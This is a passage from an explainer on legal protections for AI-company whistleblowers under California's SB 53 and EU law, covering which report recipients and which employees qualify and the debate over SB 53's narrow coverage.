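| A regulator | Protected if the engineer reasonably believes the company has broken the law | Protected if the engineer reasonably believes the company has breached the AI Act | Protected if the engineer reasonably believes the company has failed to respond to a specific danger |
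| A journalist | Not protected | Protected only if an authority has failed to act in time, or in urgent or exceptional cases | Probably not protected |

In San Francisco, whether the engineer is protected may depend on what the company has promised. If a large developer has promised in its published safety framework to record everything its agents do, leaving the recording off may violate SB 53, and the engineer is protected when reporting it to the attorney general. If the company has made no such promise, the engineer may have only a danger to report, and the engineer's job doesn't qualify for protection on that basis. A colleague on the safety team would be protected in reporting the same danger to the attorney general.

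Protection can also depend on which office receives the report. California's Office of Emergency Services accepts incident reports from the public, but SB 53 doesn't list it as a recipient for protected reports about dangers. A safety researcher who reported a danger to that office, when no law had been broken, might lose protection they would have had by writing to the attorney general instead.

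The biggest gap in these laws is that they give almost no protection to an employee who confides in an evaluator. Yet evaluators may understand the log better than anyone in government, and a company may invite them into its offices. The EU directive allows an outside organisation to run a company's internal reporting channel, so if a European office appointed its evaluator to do this, telling the evaluator about a concern would count as a protected internal report. In California, a company could promise the same protection in its employment contracts.

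The gap could matter to the three former OpenAI researchers. METR isn't a recipient covered by SB 53, so the law probably wouldn't help Korbak if OpenAI dismissed him for how he communicated with METR. The law might help him if he reasonably believed that less monitorable designs posed a specific and substantial danger, and could show that his internal objections to them contributed to his dismissal. OpenAI would then have to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed him anyway.

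### Does SB 53 protect too few people?

Critics say SB 53 protects whistleblowers less than it appears to. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. Suppose a company has 4,000 employees and 150 of them work on catastrophic risks. The other 3,850, or 96%, can't safely report a danger unless they can also point to a violation. They include the people who build the agents, run the servers and answer customers' complaints, any of whom may see the first sign of trouble. Employees who are unsure whether their job qualifies may also stay silent, because only a court can settle the question, and only after they have taken the risk of reporting.

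Narrow coverage has a reasonable defence. A court can compare a reported violation with the law, but for a reported danger it has to decide whether a technical judgement was reasonable, and a specialist's judgement is usually better. Employers also worry that someone who expects to be fired for poor work will file a safety complaint first and then call the dismissal retaliation. Employees outside the risk teams can still take a concern to a colleague who is covered and can check it before going to the state.

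This last argument is weaker than it looks, because the colleague then has to risk their career over someone else's discovery. Mistaken reports are also less of a problem than they seem, because SB 53 already requires reasonable cause and a confidential report to the attorney general limits the harm from a false alarm.

California could keep its short list of recipients and protect every employee and contractor who reports to them. It would probably receive more mistaken reports, but someone who maintains an AI agent could warn the state without first having to identify a legal violation.
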